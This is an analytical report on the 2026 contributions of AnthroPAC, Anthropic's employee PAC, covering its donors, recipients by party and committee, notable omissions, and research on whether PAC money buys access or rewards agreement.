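Donors to a company PAC can stop giving at any time, which gives them some influence even if they have no vote. *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities* (Li, 2018) examined whether they use it. Li's argument concerns PACs that seek access, which give to politicians of both parties to get a hearing from whoever holds power. Most of their donors prefer one party, and every gift to the other party may put some of them off.

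Li tested this first on real contributions. Li inferred each donor's party from the donor's own gifts to candidates and parties, then followed donors to business PACs over successive elections to see whether Democrats' and Republicans' giving to the same PAC diverged when it changed how it divided its money. This difference-in-differences design removes the effect of anything that influences all of a PAC's donors equally, such as a good year for the company.

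The online appendix to *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities* reports data on about 270,000 donors with a measurable party preference, 77 percent of whom had only ever given to one party. On average, a donor made an itemized gift to the PAC in 15 percent of the election cycles studied. Li's estimates imply that if a PAC moved all its money from Democrats to Republicans, the giving rate of purely Republican donors would rise by 7 or 8 percentage points relative to that of purely Democratic donors. That is a large effect compared with the 15 percent average, but PACs seldom change course so sharply. A 20-point shift in the party split would change the relative rate by only about 1.5 points.

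A second method produced an effect twice as large. It predicted how each PAC would divide its money from changes in which party held the districts that mattered most to that PAC. But it failed a check for trends that began before those changes, so the smaller estimate is safer.

Li then ran an experiment with 611 people who had given to a company PAC or had worked for an employer that had one. Each read two hypothetical fundraising letters from their PAC. Each letter listed nine legislators the PAC planned to support, and the number of Republicans among them was randomly set at two, five or eight. After each letter, respondents said how much they would give. They were willing to give something 48 percent of the time. Li estimated that increasing the number of legislators from the respondent's own party from two to eight raised that rate by about 16 percentage points.

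These findings suggest that any access-seeking PAC faces a trade-off when it divides its money between the parties. The split that would win the most influence per dollar is usually different from the one that would raise the most money, so the PAC has to settle somewhere between them.

AnthroPAC seems more exposed to this problem than most. Transformer lists 26 of the 51 employees who gave it $5,000 as donors to at least one Democratic candidate's campaign, and lists no employee gifts to Republican campaigns. Its tracker follows only selected candidates, so this picture of the staff's politics is incomplete. But if the donors lean Democratic, Li's results suggest that each gift AnthroPAC makes to a Republican makes its next round of fundraising a little harder. Li also found stronger reactions among people who gave their PACs more, and AnthroPAC gets most of its money from donors who gave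 the legal maximum.

The pattern may not carry over to AnthroPAC. The donors to listed companies' PACs who answered Li's survey had given those PACs an average of $534 in each two-year cycle in which they contributed, while the median AnthroPAC donor gave $2,080 in about half a year. People who give that much to a new committee may care about AI policy enough to put it above party. The press also reported from the first day that AnthroPAC would support both parties, so employees who disliked the idea could have chosen not to give, and those who gave may tolerate it better than Li's donors did. One election is not enough to settle this, because the effect Li measured appears in whether donors return. The filings for 2027 and 2028 will be the first real test, especially for donors who have to decide each year whether to give again.

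### Do employees follow their company's PAC?

The workplace might also influence employees' political donations. *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions* (Stuckatz, 2021) linked the donations of employees at 12,737 American public companies to those of the companies' PACs between 2003 and 2018. It found that 16.7 percent of the employees' donations went to candidates whom their employer's PAC also supported.

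That share is large enough to cast doubt on the common assumption that individuals give only out of personal conviction. Employees may hear at work that a certain senator matters to the company, or realize that the senator's decisions affect their jobs. Still, five sixths of the donations went elsewhere, and the overlap alone does not prove that employees followed their employer's lead. An employee and a PAC in the same state may both support a local incumbent for unrelated reasons.

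So far, Anthropic employees' own political gifts seem to differ from AnthroPAC's. Transformer's page lists employees' direct gifts to seven candidates, including Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California. All seven are Democrats, and AnthroPAC gave to none of them. The employees who supported these candidates were evidently not copying AnthroPAC's choices, nor was its board simply adding to its donors' own gifts.

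The comparison with Stuckatz is loose, though. Transformer selects recipients for their connection with AI, so its list can't produce a percentage comparable to Stuckatz's 16.7. Stuckatz's data also end three years before Anthropic was founded, and they come from companies whose employees had up to 15 years to learn which politicians their PAC favored. AnthroPAC's donors had only a few months before November 2026 to form any habit of following the committee's choices.

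## Where AnthroPAC's money went

AnthroPAC gave money to the campaigns of members of Congress and congressional candidates, and to committees that support them. Transformer lists contributions to 81 candidates and 21 payments to other committees, totaling $321,750.

| Type of recipient | Number of recipients | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates' campaigns | 81 | $198,250 | 62% |
| National party committees | 4 | $60,000 | 19% |
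| Groups tied to a caucus or wing of a party | 6 | $30,000 | 9% |
| Leadership PACs and similar committees | 10 | $33,500 | 10% |

A leadership PAC is a committee that a member of Congress runs, mostly to give money to other politicians. The last row covers 11 payments, because Fongress PAC appears twice.

### How complete are these figures?

Transformer's total for candidates is dated December 1, 2026, but its figures for what AnthroPAC had raised and spent stop at October 14. The later date is probably when the site last checked for new filings, since Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the site updates its FEC data every six hours. AnthroPAC's report for October 15 to November 23 was not due until December 3.

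The sums also suggest that the list stops in mid-October. The listed payments total only $81 more than the $321,669 that AnthroPAC had spent by October 14. If the list included many later gifts, the difference should be much larger.

The listed contributions exceed AnthroPAC's total spending by $81, which is impossible because contributions are part of spending. At least one entry must therefore be wrong, duplicated, later than October 14 or since cancelled. It may be the second $3,500 payment to Fongress PAC. Without that payment, the list totals $318,250, which leaves $3,419 of AnthroPAC's spending for expenses such as bank and card fees. That amount is plausible for a committee that had taken in about $400,000, but a contribution made to a candidate after October 14 could explain the discrepancy equally well.

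AnthroPAC still had $82,268 on October 14, almost three weeks before the election. If it had given all of that to one party's candidates, that party would have received about two thirds of AnthroPAC's contributions to candidates. Nothing in its earlier giving suggests it would do this, but the party split below covers the campaign only up to mid-October and could have shifted somewhat by election day.

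### The split between the parties

Of the 81 candidates, 43 were Republicans and 38 were Democrats. The table counts them by how much each received.

| Amount per candidate | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | 1 | 0 |
| $3,500 | 10 | 15 |
| $2,500 | 16 | 6 |
| $2,000 | 4 | 5 |
| $1,500 | 3 | 7 |
| $1,250 | 0 | 5 |
| $1,000 | 9 | 0 |
| **All candidates** | **43** | **38** |
| **Total given** | **$104,000** | **$94,250** |

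Republicans received $104,000, or 52 percent of the money for candidates, in amounts of $7,500, $35,000, $40,000, $8,000, $4,500 and $9,000. Democrats received $94,250, or 48 percent, in amounts of $52,500, $15,000, $10,000, $10,500 and $6,250.

Republicans received $9,750 more than Democrats, mostly because Senator James Risch of Idaho received $7,500. The other 42 Republicans received $96,500 in total, and 38 Democrats received $94,250. The median gift was $2,500 for both parties.

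AnthroPAC gave similar totals to Democrats and Republicans, but the sizes of its gifts differed somewhat. Fifteen of the 38 Democrats received $3,500, the most that a new PAC may give a candidate for one election, compared with 10 of the 43 Republicans. The typical Republican gift was $2,500. The smallest gifts, of $1,000, all went to Republicans, and the five next smallest, of $1,250, all went to Democrats.

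The amounts are so regular that AnthroPAC seems to have set a few fixed levels and assigned each politician to one according to some measure of importance. If so, the board kept to those levels closely, since Risch is the only recipient whose total does not match anyone else's.

The totals for four recipients each combine two filings. All four are Republicans: Risch, Rob Wittman of Virginia, Bill Huizenga of Michigan and Tom Emmer of Minnesota. The last three each received a total of $3,500. AnthroPAC may have moved them to a higher giving level during the campaign or given to them at two fundraising events.

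### Senators who were not on the ballot

Senators serve six-year terms, and many of those on AnthroPAC's list were not running in 2026. The next table groups recipients by the office they held during the campaign.

| | Republicans | Democrats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators on the 2026 ballot | 7 ($20,000) | 4 ($12,000) | 11 ($32,000) |
| Senators not on the 2026 ballot | 7 ($17,500) | 11 ($37,500) | 18 ($55,000) |
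| House members | 29 ($66,500) | 23 ($44,750) | 52 ($111,250) |
| **All** | **43 ($104,000)** | **38 ($94,250)** | **81 ($198,250)** |

More than a quarter of the money for candidates, $55,000, went to senators whose next election is in 2028 or 2030. They include Democrats Chuck Schumer of New York, Patty Murray of Washington and Mark Kelly of Arizona, and Republicans Bernie Moreno of Ohio and Tim Sheehy of Montana. Each of the five received $3,500.

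This is legal and fairly common. A senator's campaign committee stays open between elections, and a gift to it counts toward the limit for the senator's next race. But the money could not have helped these 18 senators win an election in November 2026. Press reports in April had described AnthroPAC as a way to give to candidates in the midterms. Bloomberg Government, for example, wrote of contributions to Washington lawmakers and preferred candidates "in the November midterm elections". A little over a third of AnthroPAC's Senate money went to candidates in those elections.

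Democrats received 57 percent of the money AnthroPAC gave to senators, and Republicans received 60 percent of what it gave to House members, which left the overall split nearly even. Republicans held the majority in both chambers at the time, so AnthroPAC was not simply giving more to the party in power.

The Democratic lead among senators comes entirely from those who were not on the ballot. In that group, Democrats received more than twice as much as Republicans. Among senators who were running, Republicans received $8,000 more than Democrats, and Risch accounts for nearly all of that difference.

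California, where Anthropic is based, accounts for 12 of the 81 recipients and $29,250, or 15 percent of the money. The state has about 10 percent of the seats in Congress. Both of its senators, Adam Schiff and Alex Padilla, received $3,500. Jay Obernolte is the only Republican among the ten California House members who received money.

### Incumbents, and the two men named Mike Rogers

Eighty of the 81 recipients were sitting members of Congress. At least one of them was running for a different seat: Representative Julia Letlow of Louisiana, who entered her state's Senate race in January.

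The possible exception is Mike Rogers, who received $2,500. Two Republican politicians have that name. One is an Alabama congressman who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon. The other is a former Michigan congressman who ran for the state's open Senate seat in 2026. Transformer gives each recipient's party but not their state, so its list doesn't show which Rogers received the money.

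The Alabama congressman is much more likely to be the recipient. The Michigan candidate would be the only person on the list from outside Congress. AnthroPAC also often gave to both leaders of a House committee, and it gave to the Alabama congressman's Democratic counterpart on the Armed Services Committee, Adam Smith of Washington. The tables here therefore count Rogers as the congressman. If that is wrong, $2,500 moves from the House total to the Senate total and the list gains one challenger, but the party totals stay the same.

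The Robert Menendez who received $1,500 is the New Jersey congressman, not his father of the same name, who resigned from the Senate in 2024 after a jury convicted him of bribery.

AnthroPAC thus supported about 15 percent of the members of Congress and probably no one else. PACs that seek access tend to favor incumbents, who usually win and already hold the votes and committee seats that matter to a company. But a PAC may also support incumbents because they share the company's views, and a list of names and amounts doesn't show which reason applied.

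### Party leaders and committees

AnthroPAC gave to many people in the leadership of the two parties, but to only one of the four who led their party in the House or Senate during the campaign. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer's campaign is on the list, but those of Speaker Mike Johnson, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries and Senate Republican leader John Thune are not.

AnthroPAC gave more widely to leaders one level down. Among House Democrats, it gave $3,500 each to Katherine Clark, the second-ranking leader; Pete Aguilar, the caucus chair; and Ted Lieu, the caucus vice chair. Among House Republicans, it gave $3,500 each to Emmer, the majority whip, and Guy Reschenthaler, his chief deputy. It gave $2,500 to Richard Hudson, who ran the House Republicans' campaign committee, and $1,000 to Lisa McClain, Aguilar's Republican counterpart.

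Committees do most of the detailed work on bills, and their chairs largely decide which bills move forward. Chairs come from the majority party, which in this Congress was the Republicans in both chambers. The next table shows which of the chairs and senior Democrats of eleven committees received money from AnthroPAC. These committees deal with technology, defense, intelligence, foreign policy or the budget.

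| Committee | Republican chair | Senior Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Brett Guthrie, $3,500 | Frank Pallone, $2,500 |
| House Armed Services | Mike Rogers, $2,500 | Adam Smith, $2,000 |
| House Intelligence | Rick Crawford, $1,000 | Jim Himes, $2,000 |
| House Foreign Affairs | Brian Mast, $2,500 | Gregory Meeks, $2,500 |
| House Science | None | Zoe Lofgren, $2,000 |
| House Appropriations | None | None |
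| Senate Commerce | None | Maria Cantwell, $3,500 |
| Senate Armed Services | None | Jack Reed, $3,500 |
| Senate Intelligence | Tom Cotton, $2,500 | Mark Warner, $2,500 |
| Senate Foreign Relations | James Risch, $7,500 | None |
| Senate Appropriations | None | Patty Murray, $3,500 |

AnthroPAC gave to nine of the eleven senior Democrats and six of the eleven Republican chairs. On three of the most powerful Senate committees (Commerce, Armed Services and Appropriations), it gave $3,500 to each senior Democrat and nothing to the chairs, Ted Cruz of Texas, Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Susan Collins of Maine. AnthroPAC gave to seven other Republican senators who were not on the ballot, so the timing of Cruz's and Wicker's next elections, in 2030, cannot be the whole reason they got nothing. A senator may also have declined a company's money or not asked for it.

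Many recipients without a leading post also sat on these committees. The next table combines the House and Senate committees in each field and compares their members' share of AnthroPAC's recipients with their approximate share of all 535 seats in Congress. It counts people in every field where they have a seat, so the rows overlap. Committee assignments change during a Congress, and the counts could be off by one or two.

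| Field | Recipients | Total given | Share of recipients | Share of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 20 | $55,750 | 25% | 15% |
| Armed services | 18 | $42,000 | 22% | 16% |
| Appropriations | 13 | $33,250 | 16% | 17% |
| Intelligence | 11 | $29,500 | 14% | 8% |

Members of the commerce committees are the most clearly overrepresented among the recipients. These committees handle much of the legislation on technology companies, including most proposals to preempt state AI laws. Members of the intelligence and armed services committees also appear more often than chance would predict. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could explain this, but any large supplier of AI to the government would have reasons to know these members.

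AnthroPAC shows no such preference for the appropriations committees, which decide how much agencies may spend. One might expect a company mainly interested in winning federal contracts to favor them. But the numbers are small, and three or four more gifts would have made the appropriations committees look much like the armed services committees.

### Party committees, caucuses and leadership PACs

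Transformer's list gives dates for the payments to other committees but not for the gifts to candidates, so only the committee payments can be put in chronological order.

| Date in 2026 | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|
| June 29 | House Republicans' campaign committee, Aspire PAC, Congressional Black Caucus PAC, CHC BOLD PAC, Elect Democratic Women, Expect More Leadership PAC | $37,500 |
| July 7 | American Security PAC | $4,000 |
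| August 6 | Senate Republicans' and Senate Democrats' campaign committees, Laurel Lee Victory Fund, Spike PAC | $37,000 |
| August 25 | Wild and Wonderful PAC, Americans Making Opportunities PAC, Fongress PAC | $10,500 |
| September 18 | Fongress PAC | $3,500 |
| September 25 | House Democrats' campaign committee, New Democrat Coalition Action Fund, House Conservatives Fund, Alabama First PAC, Winning for America PAC | $29,500 |
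| September 30 | In the Arena PAC | $1,500 |

AnthroPAC made its first payments 12 weeks after it registered. The delay is not surprising, since it started with no money and had to collect some from employees first.

AnthroPAC gave $15,000 to each of the four national party committees. The two Senate committees received their money on the same day. The House Republican committee received its money on June 29, and the House Democratic committee almost three months later. But on June 29 AnthroPAC also gave $5,000 each to four groups that support House Democrats: the PACs associated with Black, Hispanic and Asian American Democrats in Congress, and a group that helps elect Democratic women.

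A fifth Democratic group, the PAC of the centrist New Democrat Coalition, received $5,000 in September. So did the House Conservatives Fund, which supports conservative House Republicans. In total, Democratic groups of this kind received $25,000 and Republican ones $5,000. This is partly because Democrats in Congress have more caucuses based on members' identity, and those caucuses have well-established PACs.

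The payments to leadership PACs and similar committees, by contrast, lean Republican, judging by the committees' names and sponsors. Fongress PAC takes its name from Vince Fong, a California Republican. Wild and Wonderful PAC belongs to Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican senator from West Virginia. The Laurel Lee Victory Fund raises money for a Florida Republican in the House and for allied committees. Capito sits on the Senate Commerce Committee and Lee on House Energy and Commerce, so AnthroPAC's money reached more members of the commerce committees than its gifts to candidates alone would suggest.

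Transformer does not give a party for the other seven committees, which received $19,500 in total. Even so, AnthroPAC's gifts to candidates and committees together were split almost evenly between the parties. Republicans would have received 48 percent of the total if all seven committees were Democratic, and 54 percent if all seven were Republican.

### The two gifts to Senator Risch

Risch received more than twice as much as anyone else on the list. He chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and sits on the Intelligence Committee. He was also an ally of President Trump, who had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *Senator Risch Announces Re-election Campaign, Trump Endorses Risch* quotes Trump's praise for the senator's "tremendous job".

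Risch hardly needed the money. According to the FEC's *Congressional Candidate Table 5* (2026), his campaign had $3.9 million in the bank and no debts at the end of 2025. It had already received $657,750 from PACs and other committees, and AnthroPAC's $7,500 is equal to about 1 percent of that. Todd Achilles, an independent running for the same seat, had raised $220,749 in total.

The $7,500 is lawful only if the two gifts were for different elections and AnthroPAC made the larger one after its limit rose, in October at the earliest. Idaho held its primary on May 19, News From The States reported, almost six weeks before AnthroPAC's first dated payment to any committee. That timing casts doubt on the obvious explanation, that one gift was for the primary and the other for the general election.

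The gifts could still have been lawful in several ways. AnthroPAC may have given to Risch in its first weeks, before the primary, and again in October. A gift made after a primary can also count toward it, but only to pay off debts from that race, which are unlikely for a campaign with so much cash. Or one of the gifts may have been for Risch's next race, in 2032, which would be consistent with AnthroPAC's gifts to other senators years before their elections.

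One gift may also have been too large. The campaign would then normally have 60 days to refund the excess or, with AnthroPAC's written consent, assign it to another election. PACs routinely make such mistakes, and a correction would appear only in later reports. Transformer's list doesn't give the dates of the two gifts or the elections they were for, and without these nobody can tell whether AnthroPAC broke the limit.

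### Who is missing from the list

AnthroPAC gave nothing to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, the best-known supporters of AI regulation among the 2026 candidates. Bores, a New York state legislator, and Wiener, a California state senator, had both written state laws on AI safety and were running for open House seats as Democrats. By Transformer's count, Anthropic's employees personally gave $263,000 to Bores and $202,199 to Wiener. Each of these sums is larger than what AnthroPAC gave to all 81 of its candidates combined.

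Manny Rutinel, a Colorado state legislator, received the third-largest amount from employees, $191,863. Employees gave smaller amounts to four other Democrats, including Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed, who were competing for their party's Senate nomination in Michigan. Of the seven Democrats on Transformer's list of employee gifts, only Valerie Foushee of North Carolina was a member of Congress at the time.

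Much of this giving happened before AnthroPAC existed. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March. Donors gave more than $12,500 each on average, which implies about 70 people. AnthroPAC could have added little to such sums, since even the higher limit it could qualify for in October was $5,000 per candidate per election.

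Timing may explain Bores's absence. He lost the primary to Micah Lasher on June 23, six days before AnthroPAC's first dated payments, and AnthroPAC may not have had money to give in time. But it had existed for 11 weeks by then, and a single large donor could have funded a $3,500 gift. The Washington Examiner reported that two AI-focused super PACs had each spent millions on the race, Jobs and Democracy PAC to help Bores and Think Big to stop him.

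The simpler explanation, which fits every case except Foushee's, is that AnthroPAC gave to sitting members of Congress, and most of the employees' favorites were not in Congress. Endorsing Bores or Wiener would also have meant taking sides in a contest among Democrats, which a company PAC that wants good relations with everyone has reason to avoid. As a result, the AnthroPAC donors who had also supported these candidates funded two quite different political strategies.

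Besides Cruz, the list omits two Republican senators who were active on AI and had opposed blocking state AI laws, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn was running for governor, so a gift to a federal campaign would have made little sense. Hawley was not up for election until 2030, but neither were Moreno and Sheehy, who received $3,500 each.

### How the recipients fared on November 3

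Eighteen of the recipients were senators who were not on the ballot. Most of the others held safe seats, where a gift of a few thousand dollars could not have changed the result. The number of recipients who won would therefore mostly reflect how many safe incumbents AnthroPAC had picked.

The gifts might have mattered in only a few races. Nine of the House recipients won by less than seven percentage points in 2024. Seven are Democrats: Derek Tran of California, Marcy Kaptur of Ohio, Don Davis of North Carolina, Gabe Vasquez of New Mexico, Kristen McDonald Rivet of Michigan, and Vicente Gonzalez and Henry Cuellar of Texas. The two Republicans are Tom Barrett of Michigan and Zach Nunn of Iowa. In the Senate, Jon Husted of Ohio, appointed by the governor in 2025, faced a hard race to keep his seat.

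These ten politicians received $17,250, or about 9 percent of the money for candidates. The seven House Democrats received between $1,250 and $1,500 each, and the three Republicans received $2,500 each. All ten got less than many colleagues who had no serious opponent, so AnthroPAC evidently did not base the amounts on whether the money could swing a seat.

Republicans did badly in the races that attracted the most money. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) measures how much of each group's outside spending (money spent independently of the campaigns) supported the winner or opposed the loser. It covers FEC filings through November 13 and races with a declared result.

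| Group | Party it supports | Called races | Spending on the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinSenate | Democratic | 11 | $281.5 million of $281.5 million (100%) |
| SLF PAC | Republican | 14 | $9.4 million of $345.1 million (3%) |
| HMP | Democratic | 57 | $251.6 million of $275.8 million (91%) |
| CLF | Republican | 53 | $8.2 million of $221.5 million (4%) |

WinSenate and SLF PAC focus on Senate races, while HMP and CLF focus on House races. The four groups' results imply that Democrats won nearly all of the contested races where the groups spent heavily.

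Husted therefore probably lost. SLF PAC spent a total of only $9.4 million on the winning side in its called races. Husted can be among those winners only if the group spent less than that in Ohio, a large state with one of the year's most prominent Senate contests. This reasoning is weaker for Barrett and Nunn, because a House race costs much less and CLF's $8.2 million could include one or two close wins. But both were defending the kind of seat that Republicans mostly lost.

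The seven Democrats probably did better as a group. But Texas, Ohio and North Carolina had redrawn the districts of Cuellar, Gonzalez, Kaptur and Davis since 2024 to make them more Republican, which made their races harder than their 2024 results suggest. HMP also spent $24.2 million on the losing side, so one or more of the four could have lost even in a good year for their party.

Outside spending was a poor predictor of the results. PaidForPolitics found that 44 percent of the $3.2 billion spent in called general-election races had backed the winner. The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69 percent, but groups often spend on candidates who are already ahead. AnthroPAC's gifts to candidates equaled about one sixteen-thousandth of the $3.2 billion, and more than a quarter of them went to senators whose seats are next up for election in 2028 or 2030.

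## Shared positions or access: what the contributions were for

Company PACs have three broad reasons to give to politicians. They may want to elect allies, to reward politicians who already agree with them so that those politicians keep it up and others notice, or to get a hearing from whoever holds power, regardless of that person's views. AnthroPAC cannot have been trying to win a 2026 race when it gave to a senator who is not up for election until 2030, so it must have had another purpose.

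Press reports in April said that AnthroPAC would support candidates whose views fit Anthropic's interests, a description that fits a committee trying to elect allies or reward agreement. A committee seeking access would also give to people who disagree with it, so its filings should show a different pattern.

| Aim | Who would receive money | How the committee would divide it |
|---|---|---|
| Electing allies | Candidates who agree with the company, including newcomers | Large gifts in close races and contested primaries, little or nothing in safe seats |
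| Rewarding agreement | Members of Congress who have voted or spoken for its positions | More for the most helpful, nothing for opponents |
| Access | Party leaders, committee chairs and senior members of both parties, whatever their views | Modest gifts in similar amounts, moving elsewhere when a member loses a post |

Good evidence supports the last entry in the table. In *Money in Exile* (2016), Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer studied members of Congress who lost their committee seats because their party lost its majority. Business PACs sharply cut their contributions to these members, whose views had presumably not changed.

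AnthroPAC gave almost entirely to incumbents, mostly those with safe seats or no election that year, so electing allies was clearly not its main aim. Anthropic's employees did try to elect allies with their own direct donations. Thirty of them each gave Alex Bores the legal maximum of $7,000, according to Transformer's list. Together they supplied about 80 percent of the staff's donations to him.

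Contributions made to reward agreement are hard to distinguish from those made to gain access, because a committee chair may also agree with the company. Contributions to powerful members who disagree with Anthropic, or to less powerful members who agree with it, are more informative. Identifying these cases requires knowing what Anthropic wanted.

### What Anthropic wanted from Congress

The clearest list of priorities that Anthropic endorses is in its February statement announcing its gift to Public First Action (Anthropic, 2026). The statement sets out four priorities for the group.

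One is transparency. Anthropic wants the companies that build the most powerful models to show the public how they manage the risks, but it would exempt smaller developers. It had already endorsed a California law of this kind, SB 53, in 2025.

Anthropic wants a federal framework for AI but opposes preempting state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". A politician who favors preemption could therefore agree with Anthropic only if they also want a strict federal law to replace the state ones.

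Anthropic also wants export controls to keep the most advanced AI chips from China and other rivals of the United States. Its remaining priority is targeted regulation of the most immediate dangers, which it identifies as AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Lobbying disclosures show further subjects that matter to Anthropic as a business. The company's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists 12 numbered bills, three of them about chips and export controls. It also covers energy for data centers, health care, children's online safety and "distillation", which means training a model on the output of a competitor's better model.

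Much of the report concerns government procurement. Anthropic lobbied on Pentagon purchasing, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy", the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon. It also lobbied on two Senate bills about military AI and on renewing the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon had threatened to use against it. Lobbying reports have to name subjects and bills but not the filer's position, so they don't show what Anthropic asked for.

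In late 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic countered in its February statement that effective regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

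The answer is fairly convincing on transparency, because a rule that binds only the largest developers burdens Anthropic and exempts its small competitors. It is less convincing on export controls and distillation, where the policies Anthropic defends on security grounds would also hold back its Chinese rivals. Procurement is an ordinary commercial interest. "Candidates whose positions match Anthropic's interests" could therefore mean people who favor AI safety rules, people who are tough on China, or people who thought the Pentagon had treated a supplier badly.

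### Eight recipients and their records

The Senate's 2025 vote on a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws can't explain why the committee picked some senators over others, because all but one senator took Anthropic's side. Republicans had put the moratorium into a large tax and spending bill. OpenAI and Google had pushed for it and Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to take it out.

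The House vote is little better as evidence of members' positions on the moratorium, because the bill was mostly about taxes and health spending. On May 22, 2025, the House passed the bill 215 to 214 with the moratorium still in it. Nearly every Republican voted yes, and every Democrat who voted said no.

Members' sponsored bills and public positions are more useful. The next table compares those of eight recipients with Anthropic's aims. These eight are among the members most active on AI, so they are not typical of the 81, many of whom have little record on the subject.

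| Recipient | Record on AI | Agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Brett Guthrie, Republican, Kentucky | Chairs the House committee that wrote the moratorium | Opposed on preemption |
| Jay Obernolte, Republican, California | Defended the moratorium; sponsored a 2024 bill to put the government's AI testing institute on a permanent footing | Mixed |
| Brian Mast, Republican, Florida | Sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced chips; voted for the House bill with the moratorium | Agrees on export controls |
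| Tom Cotton, Republican, Arkansas | Sponsored the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are | Agrees on export controls |
| Ted Lieu, Democrat, California | Opposes preemption without federal rules; sponsored a 2023 bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons | Agrees |
| Maria Cantwell, Democrat, Washington | Worked with Republican Marsha Blackburn to remove the moratorium; sponsored a 2024 bill to establish the testing institute in law | Agrees |
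| Mark Warner, Democrat, Virginia | Signed a 2025 letter against selling certain Nvidia chips to China; co-wrote a bill to make companies report layoffs due to AI | Agrees on export controls |
| Zoe Lofgren, Democrat, California | Voted against the House bill with the moratorium; opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 | Mixed |

Guthrie is the clearest case of a recipient who opposed an Anthropic position. His committee, Energy and Commerce, put the moratorium into the House bill without any federal safeguards in return, and Dario Amodei criticized the idea in the *New York Times* that June as far too blunt. AnthroPAC still gave Guthrie $3,500, the same amount it gave Cantwell, who had helped defeat the moratorium in the Senate. The equal contributions were more likely meant to gain access than to reward agreement, because Guthrie chairs the House committee most likely to write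 a federal AI law and Cantwell is the senior Democrat on its Senate counterpart.

In 2024, before the argument over the moratorium, Obernolte and Lieu co-chaired a bipartisan House task force on AI. Obernolte, who has a graduate degree in AI, favors a single national standard that would override state laws, and he defended the moratorium as a way to give Congress time to write one. But his 2024 bill would have secured the future of a federal institute that tests advanced models, and Anthropic agreed that year to let the institute test its models. Whether he and Anthropic agree on preemption depends on how strict the national standard would be.

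Lieu's view is close to Anthropic's. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), he said there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". He also pointed out that many Democrats had just supported a children's safety bill with a federal privacy standard as a floor, which leaves states free to go further. In the same article, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that state laws were "hurting innovation" and that overriding them would be the foundation of anything House Republicans did. An advocate of Anthropic's position would therefore have had more to gain from persuading Republican leaders than from talking to Lieu again.

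Lofgren's record shows that party is a poor guide to these questions. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. After winning amendments, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

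Seven of the eight therefore agreed with Anthropic on something important, but this is weak support for the April description because Anthropic's aims are so broad. Export controls are popular with defense-minded Republicans, and most Democrats oppose preemption without new federal rules, so a committee that picked members of Congress at random would also find many who partly agreed with Anthropic.

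Closer agreement with Anthropic did not bring larger gifts either. Mast and Cotton, who had sponsored the kind of bills Anthropic wanted, each received $1,000 less than Guthrie.

The omissions are harder to explain. AnthroPAC gave nothing to Josh Hawley, who opposed the moratorium and co-sponsored a 2025 bill to make developers submit advanced models for federal testing, though a committee that rewarded agreement should have supported him. It also gave nothing to Cruz, whom a committee seeking access should have supported because he chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. Either senator may have declined its money or not asked for it. On balance, access explains more of the list than agreement does, mainly because of Guthrie and the preference for senior members, but AnthroPAC seems to have sought access mostly among people with whom Anthropic had at least something in common.

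### What do contributions buy?

If AnthroPAC was paying for access, it matters whether contributions of this size bring any. Researchers have disagreed for decades, partly because the question is hard to study. Companies give to politicians who already favor them, so a link between money and votes does not show that the money changed the votes.

Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder (2003) argued in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* that companies would have spent far more on contributions if contributions bought policy. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, at a time when the federal government was spending about $1.8 trillion a year. Legal limits don't explain the low spending, since only about 4 percent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came close to the $10,000 limit for two elections, and the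 average was $1,700.

They also reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three quarters of the tests, money had either no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. In their own analysis of members' votes, the apparent effect of contributions largely disappeared once they accounted for each member's party, views and district. They concluded that most political giving is a form of participation, like volunteering for a campaign, and that donors give because they care about politics.

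AnthroPAC fits this picture in some respects. Its average gift to a candidate was about $2,450, which is unremarkable given that prices have nearly doubled since 2000. Many of its donors had already spent their own money on candidates they believed in, so they care about politics for its own sake. But the donors did not choose the recipients, and a board can use money given out of conviction for a more practical purpose.

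Two replies weakened the conclusion. Thomas Stratmann (2005), in *Some Talk: Money in Politics*, combined the results of the earlier voting studies statistically instead of counting how many had found an effect. Small studies often miss a real effect, so a count of significant results can understate it. Using the combined results, he rejected the hypothesis that money had no influence on votes. Sanford Gordon, Catherine Hafer and Dimitri Landa (2007), in *Consumption or Investment?*, found that executives whose pay depended more on their company's performance were more likely to make political contributions and gave more. One would expect this if at least some of them regarded giving as an investment.

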